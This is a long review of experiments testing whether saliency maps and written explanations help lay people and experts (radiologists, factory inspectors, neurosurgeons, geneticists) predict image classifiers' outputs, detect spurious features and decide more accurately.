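Older experiments used real networks and real images, and most included a group without maps. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in a photograph. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar images and the network's output for each. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12 images, but nobody saw one for the photograph they were asked about.

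People who saw the maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Across all groups, participants were right on 79.4% of the photographs in which the network correctly found the animal, but on only 46.9% of those in which it detected an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% of those in which it missed one. They expected the network to be right about two-thirds of the time, but it was right on only 6 of the 14 photographs. These comparisons are rough because the study included no photographs in which the network correctly reported that there was no animal.

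Participants who saw the maps also talked more about legs, tails and outlines, and less about background and colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that the maps could draw attention away from properties such as contrast or lighting, which affect a network's output but which a map can't locate in any one part of the image.

A much larger study found that the benefit depends on the task. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and tested six explanation methods on three tasks. Participants studied a few images with the model's outputs and heat maps, then predicted its outputs for new images without maps, so they couldn't read the answers off a map. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw maps of the eye-catching parts of each image, computed without the model.

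In the first task, the model was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. By the last of three rounds, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of its outputs correctly, compared with 62.9% for people without maps and 61.4% for those with the maps computed without the model. This is the best result for saliency maps in any of these studies. In the second task, a model sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople find hard to tell apart. Maps helped again, but less. The plain gradient did best, although it had been one of the weakest methods in the first task, and Grad-CAM was no longer reliably better than no map.

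The third task was to predict when a network would confuse kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six methods helped. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because the maps for both species highlight regions that look alike. A highlighted ear doesn't show whether the network responded to its width or its pointed shape, so this seems to be a real case of the partial explanation problem. Deletion scores didn't explain why the maps failed on the foxes. On the other two tasks, some of the methods scoring best for faithfulness were among the least useful to people.

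In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave 320 lay participants a different task, judging whether the AI's label for a photograph was correct. All participants saw the label and the AI's confidence score, and some also saw a heat map or three similar training images. The test deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes.

| Shown with the label and confidence score | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
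|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Map computed without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On the everyday photographs, a Grad-CAM map was no more useful than a map that had nothing to do with the classifier. But when the results are weighted to match the usual mix of easy and hard photographs, leaving out images altered to fool the AI, people with heat maps scored up to 88.8% on everyday photographs, compared with 84.8% for people with only the confidence score. On dog breeds, people with heat maps still did worse than the AI alone.

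Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether a map's overlap with a hand-drawn box around the object predicted how well people performed using the map. The correlation was at most 0.22. Eleven machine learning researchers took a version of the test. The six who saw similar training images averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps averaged 68.0%, but these groups are too small to support strong conclusions.

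Studies like these are expensive, and some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can predict an output correctly from the input alone, without using the explanation.

### Three ways to choose the best map

A hospital choosing between explanation methods could ask users which maps they like, test how well users perform with the maps, or compare the methods' scores in machine tests. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) used all three approaches, with 166 graduates in information and communication technology as the users. Each person saw maps from one of three explanation methods.

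In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three images from one category and the saliency maps for those images. They estimated what percentage of that category the network classified correctly, then guessed which of six more images it would get right.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and satisfaction | no difference | no difference | no difference |
| Average error in the accuracy estimate | 18 points | 20 points | 21 points |
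| Wrong guesses about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Machine measures on which it was best | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Participants did best with Grad-CAM, although its lead over Guided Backprop on single images could be due to chance. Guided Backprop, which failed the scrambling test, did best on the machine measures, including two of the three meant to capture faithfulness. The ratings showed no difference between the methods.

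Individual measures were no better as a guide. Better deletion scores went with better accuracy estimates for Guided Backprop and LIME, but better insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME. Each result rests on only 12 image categories, so it could easily change in another study.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the losing methods. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's photograph was faint, and the Guided Backprop maps had no photograph behind them, although participants could see the original above each map. Kares and colleagues also had no group without maps. Error rates were 37% to 40%, and guessing would give 50%, so the maps may have contributed very little.

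### Planting a tag, a stripe or a blur

For a hospital, discovering that its model relies on a spurious feature matters more than predicting the model's ordinary outputs. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Accuracy figures often don't reveal this reliance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that the test images often contain the same spurious features as the training images, so the model does well on both.

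In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would reveal a model's reliance on a spurious feature to someone who didn't know about it. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

They built models with this fault on purpose, using hand X-rays (to estimate a child's stage of development), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In the training images for a single class, such as children before puberty, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check that a model had learned to depend on the addition, they calculated a spurious score:

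$$\text{score} = P(\text{model predicts class } j \text{ with the feature added} \mid \text{it predicts another class without it})$$

Suppose a model assigns 100 hand X-rays to age groups other than "before puberty", and the researchers then paste the tag onto all of them. If 90 predictions switch to "before puberty", the score is 0.90. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three features.

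They then used SSIM to compare saliency maps from both kinds of model. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They measured three things:

- **Known-signal detection** compares the spurious model's map for an image that contains the feature with an ideal map that highlights only the feature. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the two models' maps for an ordinary image without the feature. A high value is bad, because the spurious model's maps then look normal.
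- **False alarm** compares the two models' maps for an image that contains the feature. A high value is bad, because the normal model's maps then look like those of a model that relies on the feature.

The results for the hand X-rays were as follows.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
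| Known-signal detection, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern, blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps highlight a tag fairly well when the model relies on it, but they almost completely fail to highlight the blur, even when somebody knows to look for it. This matters in medicine because spurious features aren't always distinct objects in the image. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, which may not correspond to any single spot on an X-ray that a map could highlight.

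Maps from normal models also tended to highlight the tag, although those models had not learned to use it. A radiologist who sees the tag highlighted therefore can't conclude that the model depends on it. *Feature salience* (2026) reports experiments with watermarks and image lightness, and similarly concludes that explanations reflect how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task.

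Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that people can't use the maps to detect a feature they don't already suspect. The scores support this well for Guided Backprop, whose maps for the two models were very similar. The other three methods produced maps that were only weakly similar, but the engineer has only one model and so can't make this comparison. Maps from two normal models might also have rather low similarity scores, particularly with noisy methods, because noise lowers SSIM.

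A simpler obstacle is that a map can't highlight the tag if the images she inspects don't contain it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch in its training images. When the network misclassified an image without the patch, Grad-CAM could not show why. The paper's own method looks for the cause in the training images, and it highlighted the patch there.

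### Two hundred people look for the fault

Adebayo and colleagues also gave the explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they would be to recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious features but not the other.

Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps and others saw only the model's predictions. The study also included two other kinds of explanation. Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on something the user defines with example images, such as "tag" or "floppy ears". Influential training images are those that most affected the model's performance on a given image. The table gives the median ratings.

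| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw only predictions rated the spurious model 4, as if nothing were wrong. People who saw any of the three explanations rated it 3, a statistically significant difference. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt, but Adebayo and colleagues do not count a 3, the middle of the scale, as conclusive rejection. We can't tell from the ratings whether participants had spotted the spurious feature or just found the explanations odd, and people who saw influential training images gave every model a 3.

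The warning didn't help people with SmoothGrad maps, whose median stayed at 3. Only the group with concept scores went down to 2, perhaps because a concept score gives a number for a named feature, while people with a map have to decide how bright is too bright.

The study's main lesson is that a saliency map can help confirm a visible spurious feature that somebody already suspects, but can't be relied on to reveal one that nobody suspects. To confirm a suspicion, the map must be of an image that contains the feature and must explain the class the feature is tied to. Normal models' maps also highlight tags, so a better check is to paste the suspected tag onto other images and count how many predictions change.

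People may also neglect saliency maps when they have easier information to use. Nguyen and colleagues report that participants in an earlier debugging study, led by Adebayo, relied heavily on the predicted labels rather than the maps. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated part of that study with a computer program as the participant. The program had to detect a fault involving wrong labels, and it was right more than 95% of the time when it had the model's prediction, but only 50% to 65% of the time with saliency maps.

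### Shortcuts that people did find

Saliency maps have exposed spurious features in some well-known cases. Researchers call models that rely on such features "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioners' faces (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a source tag printed on many of the horse photographs.

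SpRAy computes maps for many images and groups the maps that look alike, so someone can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of single maps. The inspector doesn't need to suspect a tag beforehand, which makes this a counterexample to the idea that maps only confirm suspicions. But the conditions were favourable. The tag was visible, took up a small area, and was present in the images examined, and it takes no expertise to know that a printed tag isn't part of a horse.

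The husky and wolf experiment by Colin and colleagues is stronger evidence, because the participants were lay people and nobody told them about the background. Grad-CAM maps clearly helped them predict the biased model's outputs. But the spurious feature was again easy to see. The researchers also ensured that half of the outputs were wrong, which gave participants good reason to doubt that the model was using the animal. A radiologist who uses an accurate model might rarely see a revealing mistake. Baer and colleagues also found that people can predict a model's outputs without being able to name the features it uses.

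The first well-known test with huskies and wolves, by Ribeiro and colleagues, was less demanding. Participants saw the model's predictions and said whether they trusted it, then saw the same predictions with explanations and answered again. Trust fell, but seeing the mistakes a second time may have contributed.

Newer work tries to automate the search. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extracted the parts of recordings that explained a classifier's decisions and had AI models describe them in words. Another AI model then listed the recurring concepts for a person to check. The method revealed that one classifier used laughter to predict applause. The researchers didn't have to tell the software what to look for, but they knew what there was to find because they had chosen the recordings to control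 which spurious features were present.

An unplanned fault is likely to be messier. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) deals with models whose spurious features are unknown and vary from image to image. It points out that finding a group of images on which a model fails doesn't show whether the cause is one spurious feature, several, or the absence of the evidence the model should have used.

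In some studies that appear to test whether people can discover a model's flaws, the instructions reveal what kind of flaw to look for. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants read about a model that mistook snow for a sign of wolves before they marked the concepts they thought were spurious. For one of the two models in the study, the researchers had also added some suspicious concepts to the list. This is a reasonable way to test whether people can help repair a model, but it doesn't test whether they would notice a problem without being told to look for one.

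### Almost no domain experts

None of these studies recruited people for their skill in reading medical images. Baer and colleagues required a degree, Kares and colleagues required a background in computing, and Colin and colleagues recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. The experts in Nguyen and colleagues' study had expertise in machine learning but not in dogs.

A radiologist might be better than a layperson at finding a spurious feature because she knows what should matter. She would know immediately that a hospital tag isn't a sign of arthritis, while a layperson might wonder whether it meant something. She loses that advantage if the model relies on something she can't see, such as the type of scanner. Her knowledge could also mislead her, because if a map covers a plausible part of the lung, she can easily think of a medical reason for it that the model never used.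 Someone looking at meaningless jagged lines can't do that.

Baer and colleagues propose an experiment closer to her situation. In their study the AI was always right, so a map that correctly showed what the AI used also showed the right evidence for the task. They suggest varying these separately, to test whether people notice when an accurate map shows that the AI is following a bad rule, and what happens when a map shows the right evidence for the task but not what the AI used.

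## Experiments with experts who decide with and without heat maps

Researchers have given heat maps to radiologists, factory inspectors and other specialists on tasks close to their own work, and compared their decisions with and without the maps. The maps clearly raised accuracy in some experiments but made no measurable difference in others. Even a clear rise needs a closer look, because a map can raise accuracy merely by being persuasive.

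### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question about 100 X-rays and gets 80 right. A radiologist follows it 80% of the time, regardless of whether it is right. She accepts 64 of the 80 right answers and overrules 4 of the 20 wrong ones, so she gets 68 cases right. Adding a heat map makes her more willing to agree, and she now follows 90% of the answers, again regardless of whether they are right. She accepts 72 right answers and overrules 2 wrong ones, so she gets 74 cases right. Her score rises by six points, but she catches half as many of the AI's errors.

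If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and she follows right advice at rate *r* and wrong advice at rate *w*, then

$$\text{accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct out of 100 | AI errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a map | 80% | 80% | 68 | 4 of 20 |
| With a merely persuasive map | 90% | 90% | 74 | 2 of 20 |
| With a map that exposes errors | 80% | 50% | 74 | 10 of 20 |

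The last two rows have the same accuracy, but only the map in the last row helps her tell good advice from bad. An experiment can distinguish the two cases only if it reports *r* and *w* separately.

### Circuit boards and lung lesions

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest evidence for heat maps. The researchers registered their hypotheses, then ran two experiments in which they randomly assigned experts to see either the AI's score alone or the same score with a heat map. The map was therefore the only planned difference between the groups.

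In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In the second, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had at least one. The score ran from 0 to 100, and anything below 90 was a warning. Participants knew that the AI could make mistakes but not how often.

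Only 14% of the images had a defect or lesion, so someone who passed every image would be right 86% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of abnormal images caught and the share of normal images passed. Passing every image would score 50%.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, score and map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
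| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The maps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points in the factory (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). Neither group took longer to decide with them.

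The factory result strongly favors heat maps. Workers with maps followed the AI's correct scores more often and overruled its wrong ones more often, and 19 of the 26 did better than the AI alone.

The radiologists' result is more mixed, because with the maps they followed more of the AI's correct outputs but overruled fewer of its wrong ones. Senoner and colleagues attribute the gains to experts both following good advice and overruling bad advice more often, which fits the factory results but not the radiologists'. The maps also didn't help the radiologists find more lesions. Their whole gain came from fewer false alarms, which by these figures fell from about 14 to about 10 of the 43 clear X-rays. That reduction matters because a false alarm can send a healthy person for a CT scan. But if the AI had been wrong on half of the X-rays, and the radiologists had followed and overruled it at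 the same rates as in the experiment, the maps would still have raised their plain accuracy slightly, even though they would have accepted more of the AI's errors.

All the evidence about wrong advice rests on very few images. According to the supplement by Senoner and colleagues, the AI was wrong on five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays, with three false alarms and two misses in each set. The factory workers' improvement in overruling the AI therefore amounts to about half a board per person, and the radiologists' decline to about a third of an X-ray. More participants wouldn't solve this, because the five images in each set might be unusual. Participants also saw the AI's score from the start, so "followed" means only that their final answer matched the AI's.

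### Two different kinds of map

The radiologists saw Grad-CAM maps computed from a neural network. The factory's AI was much simpler and compared each picture with pictures of faultless boards using SSIM, the similarity measure also used in the scrambling test. The score measured how closely the new board matched the faultless ones, and the map showed where it differed. This map is closer to a breakdown of the score than to a post hoc explanation of an opaque model.

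The heat map also gave the workers something to check, because the screen included a reference picture of a faultless board, as is normal at Siemens. Suppose dust on a good board brings the score below 90. The map lights up at the dusty spot, and the worker compares that spot with the reference picture, sees that every component is in place and approves the board. Or suppose one component is backwards, but the rest of the board matches so well that the score stays above 90. The map may still be bright at that component. The experiment didn't test whether workers caught the AI's errors this way, but that would explain why they overruled so many.

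A radiologist has less to check a heat map against. If a Grad-CAM map highlights a blood vessel that the network has classed as a lesion, she knows where to look, but she has no image of the same chest without a lesion for comparison. She still has to decide whether the highlighted area is a lesion, and the highlighting suggests that it is.

When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory experiment with lay people recruited online, the maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for the factory workers. The researchers had expected maps to work by letting experts compare the AI's output with what they know about the task. People without any training in circuit boards can hardly have done that, though they could check a marked spot against a reference picture.

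### Brain tumours and faces

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, tested heat maps on a task that requires more than finding the abnormality. They asked 35 neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, to decide whether the tumour in each of 25 brain scans was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. For each scan, the doctors gave their own answer, answered again after seeing the AI's grade, and gave a final answer after seeing a SmoothGrad map. The AI was right on 22 of the 25 scans.

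The researchers also counted how often the doctors were right when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Six participants stopped early, so the pooled counts don't match the average accuracies exactly.

| | Doctor alone | With the AI's grade | With grade and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Doctor right when the AI was right | 576 of 670 | 612 of 670 | 616 of 670 |
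| Doctor right when the AI was wrong | 50 of 89 | 42 of 89 | 43 of 89 |

Seeing the AI's grade significantly improved the doctors' average accuracy because they switched to agree with it. They changed 44 answers, all to match the AI's grade, and eight of those changes were for the worse. The heat map, which might have helped them undo these eight, had almost no effect. After seeing it, the doctors changed 13 of 759 decisions, nine for the better and four for the worse. When the AI was wrong, they corrected three answers after seeing the map and made two worse.

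Jin and colleagues had compared 16 explanation methods and picked the one that did best in automated tests of faithfulness, so the maps probably didn't fail because of a careless choice of method. They think the maps failed because they lacked explicit reasons and descriptions of clinical features. A neurosurgeon can usually see where the tumour is, but needs to know which of its features suggest one grade or the other. A highlight over the tumour is compatible with both grades.

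How sensible a map looked was also a poor guide to whether the AI was right. The doctors rated from 0 to 10 how closely each map matched their own judgement. One map for a correct grade averaged 3.1, while another for a wrong grade averaged 4.1.

The order of the steps may have hidden some benefit of the heat maps. The doctors had already answered twice about the same scan before they saw its map, and people can be reluctant to keep changing their answers. The AI was also wrong on only three scans, so there were few chances for the maps to help.

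In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) used more cases that the AI got wrong. They chose 18 photographs of faces so that the AI was wrong on a third of them, and asked 31 medical geneticists to decide which of five genetic syndromes each person had, if any. Everyone first answered without help. Then all the participants saw the AI's probabilities, and 13 of them also saw saliency maps and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth.

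When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 19.0 points in the group without maps and 14.6 points in the group with them, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by about the same amount in both groups, 21.3 points without maps and 20.5 points with them.

The maps may have had some effect on confidence. When the AI was wrong, confidence fell by 0.15 points on a five-point scale among people with maps and by 0.06 among people without them. When the AI was right, confidence rose more among people with maps. The differences and the groups were small, but the results suggest that a map can make an expert uneasy about bad advice without leading her to reject it.

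### A model with a deliberate bias

A model that is wrong in the same way for a whole group of patients is more worrying for a hospital than one that makes occasional mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether image-based explanations protect clinicians from such a model. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians were in the group whose AI predictions came with explanations and 231 in the group without explanations.

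In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Most of that gain came from the predictions, since adding the explanations raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not mitigate the harm.

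Senoner and colleagues suggest that seeing biased explanations made these clinicians trust the AI less, which would have reduced the benefit of the good explanations. That is possible, but clinicians in a hospital will also see good and bad predictions from the same software, so the smaller figure may be more realistic.

A clinician who notices that the highlighted area is irrelevant still has to conclude that the prediction is unreliable and then make the diagnosis herself, because doubting "pneumonia" doesn't tell her what the patient has. At best, she ends up as accurate as she would have been without the AI. In the factory, by contrast, the check that exposed a false alarm also gave the worker the right answer, because the board was sound if the suspicious spot matched the reference picture.

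### Who benefits

Specialists may need less help from a map than other doctors do. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested 106 radiologists and 117 internal or emergency medicine physicians, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in it. All of them received a suggested diagnosis for each X-ray, and in half of the cases arrows also pointed to the relevant area. The arrows raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.7 points among the non-radiologists and by 3.4 points among the radiologists, which was not significant.

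These figures don't show that radiologists benefit less. The gap between the two gains is only about two points, the researchers recruited fewer people than they had planned, and the radiologists were already so accurate that they had little room to improve. On the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help the radiologists considerably too.

The experiment also didn't test how participants handle wrong advice, because the advice was always correct. Participants got a case right by agreeing with the suggested diagnosis, so anything that made the advice more persuasive would have raised their scores. Gaube and colleagues chose this design to study an ideal case, and they warn that physicians in their earlier study, which used the same X-rays, often failed to reject wrong advice. A senior radiologist, rather than a model, drew the arrows, although half of the participants read that the advice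 came from an AI.

People with the same job can also respond very differently to the same explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of the head. Sonographers normally do this by measuring the head, so judging by eye was unfamiliar. The participants went through 65 images three times, at least a day apart. Their average error was 23.5 days on their own, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw its explanation, though the last improvement was not significant.

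The explanations showed more than an ordinary heat map does. They included parts of training images that the model had matched to parts of the new image, with the matching areas highlighted, so a clinician could see that "this looks like that". A review of 51 studies by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, links explanations based on examples or concepts to better decisions more often than it does attribution maps. The sonographers' average result gives little support to that idea.

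The explanations reduced the error of six participants, by up to 7.1 days, and increased it for the other four, by up to 4.6 days. Much of this difference seems to depend on whether the explanations made a participant more or less willing to follow the model, which was far more accurate than any unaided guess (its average error was 9.4 days). One participant's estimates agreed with the model on 49% of images before the explanations and 98% after, and that person's error fell by 7.1 days. Another participant, who wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", went from 97% agreement to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days.

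Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance. They counted participants as relying appropriately if they moved their estimate towards the model's when the model was closer to the truth than their first guess, and didn't move towards it when the model was further away. With explanations, the share of appropriate responses rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, but the difference could be due to chance.

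People who found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved. But the researchers found nothing known beforehand, such as age or experience, that predicted who would benefit. Only ten people repeated the same images, so some of the variation between them must be chance, and a hospital shouldn't expect the same proportion of its staff to do worse. It could still check each person's results during a trial, because an average may hide people whose decisions got worse.

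### Why the maps help in some tasks

The table compares accuracy when people received the same advice with and without a map. Gaube and colleagues used arrows instead of a map. The figures from Senoner and colleagues are balanced accuracy, and the rest are plain accuracy.

| Experiment | What the expert decides | Cases with wrong advice | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues, factory | Is there a defect? | 2.5% | +7.7 points |
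| Senoner and colleagues, radiologists | Is there a lung lesion? | 10% | +4.7 points |
| Gaube and colleagues, non-radiologists | Is the suggested diagnosis right? | 0% | +5.7 points |
| Gaube and colleagues, radiologists | Is the suggested diagnosis right? | 0% | +3.4 points, not significant |
| Jin and colleagues | Which grade is the tumour? | 12% | +0.8 points, not significant |
| Sümer and colleagues | Which syndrome, if any? | 33% | −2.5 points, no clear difference |

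The task explains part of the pattern. A wrong component on a crowded circuit board is hard to find but easy to recognise, so a map that points to it helps with the hard part. Workers with maps found 93% of the defects, compared with 82% for workers without them. With a brain tumour or a face, the expert already knows where to look, and showing her the location doesn't help with the difficult part, which is interpreting what she sees.

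Help with finding small lesions explains the radiologists' gain less well, because they raised fewer false alarms but didn't find more of these lesions. Perhaps they took the lack of a convincing bright spot on the map as a sign that a doubtful shadow was harmless, or perhaps the maps just made them more willing to accept a score that indicated clear lungs. The second possibility would also explain why they overruled fewer wrong outputs.

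The AI's error rate affects the size of the benefit an experiment finds. By the formula above, if a map makes people follow all advice 10 points more often on a yes-or-no task, accuracy rises by 9.5 points when the AI is wrong in 2.5% of cases but by only 3.3 points when it is wrong in a third of them. A map that only persuades people to follow advice would therefore look very helpful in the factory, but its benefit might go undetected in an experiment as small as that of Sümer and colleagues. Persuasion can't fully explain the factory result, though, because the workers also overruled more of the AI's errors.

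How well the comparison group does without heat maps matters just as much. Workers who saw only a score had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, while the AI alone had 95.6%, so they could gain a lot by trusting it more. The radiologists with only a score were also below their AI, at 79.1% against 82.2%. But the neurosurgeons had seen the AI's accuracy figures before they started, and once they had its grade they averaged 87.7%, against 88.0% for the AI. To do much better, they had to catch its mistakes, and the maps didn't enable them to do that.

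None of these experiments tested whether experts benefit from an explanation of the model or just from being shown where to look. Gaube and colleagues' arrows improved non-radiologists' answers even though no model produced them. To separate the two effects, researchers could give one group marks that look the same but come from an unrelated defect detector. Nguyen and colleagues did something similar when they gave some of their lay participants maps computed without the classifier. A factory manager may not care about the difference, since the workers catch more defects either way, but it matters to a hospital committee that wants to use the maps to check its model.

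The gain may also be smaller on the committee's own wards. Lung nodules appear on roughly one chest X-ray in 500, whereas one in seven of the X-rays in the experiment had a lesion. Senoner and colleagues think the higher rate had little influence on their findings because both groups saw the same images. That makes the comparison between the groups fair, but the maps reduced only false alarms, and radiologists who expect very few lesions probably raise fewer of those even without the maps.

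## Experiments that compare heat maps with explanations in words

Jin and colleagues suspected that heat maps did not help the neurosurgeons in their study because the maps gave no explicit reasons and described no clinical features. A written explanation can do both, as in "The cloudy area at the base of the left lung has a blurred edge, which suggests pneumonia." A doctor can check that claim against the X-ray. Language models can write such an explanation for any image, and several experiments have tested whether these explanations help people make better decisions.

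### A map, a sentence or both

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, showed 80 chest X-rays to each of 85 doctors and medical students, who had all been trained to read them but weren't specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. Twenty X-rays came with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a short written explanation, and 20 with both.

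One image classifier made all the suggestions, although participants believed they were using four different AI models. The researchers picked the cases so that the classifier was right 70% of the time. A language model attached to the classifier wrote the text explanations. It had been trained on sentences from real radiology reports, and it received the predicted finding together with the image, so it wrote in support of that finding whether or not it was present.

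Overall, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw only a map, and 7.3 points less accurate than people who saw both. The text-only group also agreed with the AI more often across all cases, 67.3% of the time against an average of 63.8% with the other explanations. A gain of 3 points on the 70% of cases where the AI was right is enough to cancel a loss of 7 points on the other 30%.

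Participants liked the text best and the maps least, preferring no explanation to a map. They guessed that the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text. A decision took 36 seconds without an explanation, 40 with a map and 43 with text.

### When the explanation and the advice don't match

Three experienced radiologists had rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for clinical correctness, not faithfulness. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating, which gave them four cases.

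| | Explanation rated low | Explanation rated high |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | Revealing: the bad explanation gives the error away | Misleading: the good explanation hides the error |
| AI right | Confusing: the bad explanation casts doubt on a right answer | Convincing: the good explanation supports a right answer |

An explanation can be largely correct while the diagnosis is wrong. For example, a text might accurately describe a cloudy area in the lung but attribute it to bleeding when the cause is fluid. In these misleading cases, people given text were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than people given no explanation. In the confusing cases, where the advice was right but the explanation was bad, people given text did better than those given maps (by 6.6 points) or both (by 5.7 points), because they followed the advice anyway. Both results are what one would expect if text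 makes people more willing to agree with the AI, more or less regardless of what the text says.

The content of a map mattered more. When the quality of the map didn't match the quality of the advice, accuracy fell by 4.9 points. When they did match (the revealing and convincing cases), accuracy was highest with both map and text, at about 84% in Kayser and colleagues' statistical model, compared with 79% with a map alone and 77% with text alone or no explanation. The advantage of the combination remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but some of the other effects did not, so it is uncertain exactly how much harm text alone does.

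Adding the map may have helped because the doctor could compare it with the text. If the text describes the base of the left lung but the map highlights the right shoulder, she has a reason to look again. Participants who correctly rejected the AI's advice rated less correct maps as more useful, which fits this explanation. Ratings of the text didn't follow that pattern.

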